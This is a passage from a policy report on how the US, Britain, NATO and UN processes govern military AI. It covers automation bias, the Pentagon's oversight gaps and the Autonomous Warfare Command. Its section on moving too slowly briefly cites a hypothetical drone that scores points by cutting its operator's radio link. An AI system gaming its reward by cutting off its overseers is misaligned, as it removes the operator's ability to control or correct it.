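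Each service also has its own doctrine. The US Air Force, for example, published Doctrine Note 25-1 on AI in 2025. Like joint doctrine, such publications are guidance for officers rather than orders.

### The risk of moving too slowly

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to make the US military "AI-first", a phrase quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In it, he judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, where a system doesn't fully do what its users intend. An extreme example would be a drone that scores points by cutting its operator's radio link.

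This judgement about speed is plausible for some systems, but it cannot be right for all of them. If enemy drones are killing soldiers every week, a jammer that works most of the time may be worth having now. The judgement is much less plausible for software that chooses fixed buildings to bomb, where a day's delay often does little harm and a mistake is permanent. Software also differs in how easily its users can spot a failure.

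Hegseth applied the idea to defences against drones in a memorandum of 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under the memorandum, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. This makes officials accountable for refusals as well as approvals, which is a sensible way to counter excessive caution.

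Under the same memorandum, one service may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids wasted work, but material changes are hard to recognise with learned systems. A detector that passed its tests over desert could behave quite differently over a city, even though its use would officially be the same. The memorandum also provides that a purchase counts as a success only if operators can use the system lawfully and safely, with the necessary training in place.

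The Pentagon has been stricter about computer code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified input and record which models and versions they used. A human must review and approve any AI-written change to a function that affects safety or security.

A similar rule for intelligence might have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship much earlier. It would have required the analyst to record that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and a second person to check the claim before the report went out. Checking every chatbot summary would be slow, but the Pentagon could follow its own coding rule and require approval only for the most important claims, such as those that could lead to the use of force.

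### Britain, NATO and other forces

Britain's Ministry of Defence took a broader approach in JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI. The directive covers AI across defence, so it would apply to a British version of Maven even though Maven is software and not a weapon. Each defence organisation must also appoint a senior officer who is accountable for its responsible use of AI. An inquiry could question that officer, though the officer may have little influence over a system bought by another part of the ministry.

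NATO members agreed in 2021 on six principles for using AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the mitigation of bias. The last covers unintended bias in AI and its data. Removing that bias would not necessarily stop officers from approving whatever the software suggests. The principles are political commitments, which each member carries out through its own national rules.

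In 2024, India's armed forces introduced a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, whose criteria include reliability, safety and transparency. China told other states in a 2021 position paper that weapon systems should remain under human control. That wording doesn't specify how much control is required. With Russia's V2U drones, for example, an operator who picks the area but not the target might still claim to have been in control.

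### International agreements

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy contains the clearest statement on automation bias. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states undertake to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The commitment covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and it is more explicit than the United States' own directive. But the declaration is not legally binding, no outside body inspects the training, and there is still little evidence that training reduces automation bias.

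UN talks on autonomous weapons could eventually produce something stronger. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A 2025 draft from the treaty's group of government experts called for measures against automation bias. In November 2026 the member states met in Geneva to decide what to do next.

States did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

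Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from major arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported negotiations. Resolutions there need only a majority, but they do not create binding law.

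An advantage of the consensus rule is that the states that build most of these weapons must accept any text. Even a modest text could change how they test weapons and train operators, while a treaty without them would have little effect on them. It is hard to predict whether the clause on automation bias will survive, but it might be easier to agree on than a ban, because armies are also harmed when their own operators trust faulty software.

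The Geneva talks do not cover software that only advises. The General Assembly has set up a separate, weaker process for that. In late 2025 it voted 167 to 5 for informal exchanges on military AI in general, with the United States and Russia among the five opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It also voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. France, Britain, Russia and the United States voted against it.

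Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the first of the informal exchanges, points out that AI already contributes to decisions about whom to target and how to weigh harm to civilians. States are drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons, but they are still only discussing the software that informs targeting decisions, which has spread fastest.

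| Text | Whom it binds | Automation bias | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | All armed forces | Not named | Investigators and courts, usually after the harm |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, for weapons only | Not named, but operators must learn a system's limits | Pentagon testers, and senior officials for some weapons |
| US joint targeting doctrine | Guides US forces | Warning about depending too much on AI output | Commanders |
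| NATO principles | Members, politically | Not named | Each member |
| Political Declaration | States that endorse it, politically | Named, with a commitment to training | Each state |
| UN draft of 2025 | Nobody yet | Named | Undecided |

### Who checks compliance at the Pentagon

In a 2021 memo, the Pentagon adopted six tenets for responsible AI that cover advisory software as well as weapons. They stress oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use. However, Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, told KJZZ that the memo does not have the force of a department instruction.

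On 14 October 2026, the GAO reported on how well the Pentagon was following the tenets. It surveyed officials from ten AI projects, out of more than 300, that did work such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

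The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the whole Pentagon, and some projects were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying because users of an unmonitored system may never learn that it has become less accurate.

The division that is supposed to help projects follow the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. With more than 300 projects, three people would have about two working days per project per year if they did nothing else. A full staff of ten would have seven to eight. These figures only give a sense of scale, because the division was never meant to inspect each project itself.

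Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told the GAO that more collaboration might have eased problems they faced in that period. One such problem was that offices interpreted the same guidance differently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

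The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. But officials had told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. In August 2025, to speed up the adoption of AI, the Pentagon had moved its chief AI office, which includes the responsible-AI division, under the head of research and engineering. The office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

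Owen Daniels of CSET argued in Military Times that responsible AI is AI that works in operations. By that reasoning, filling the posts would support the January strategy, because commanders can use a system more freely once they know where it fails. The GAO made a similar argument when it linked the staff shortage to slower adoption. This argument is strongest for testing and training, and weaker for reviews that may end in a refusal, because those reviews do slow adoption and it is sometimes right that they do.

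Congress has mostly asked questions. In September 2026, three Democratic senators wrote that the agencies appeared to be putting speed ahead of effective governance. Oliverio reported that witnesses at a House hearing on September 16 said human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. Nobody from the Pentagon testified, so members could not ask an official how long reviewers spend on a target. The commission that held the hearing has no power to advance legislation.

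### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is building a much larger organisation to field autonomous weapons. In a memo on 30 September 2026, Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The project will shape spending on autonomous systems and test a faster way to buy them, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The next day, the Army ordered its units to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 fiscal year.

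Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders issued further guidance exactly two months after Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command. They plan to choose a commander for the president to nominate by early January, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The president can create the command without a new law, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and some of the buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

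The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command in Section 917 of its defence bill for 2027. The command would have its own budget, career paths for specialists and the authority to run operational tests. Permanent specialists could help with a problem Hawley found in Patriot units, where soldiers changed jobs before becoming proficient. People who know a system well can also design harder tests for it, but a command under pressure to field weapons quickly would be judging whether they were ready. That risk would be greater if its tests replaced those of the Pentagon's independent test office instead of adding to them. The House has no matching provision, and Defense Daily describes support for the command in Congress as tenuous.
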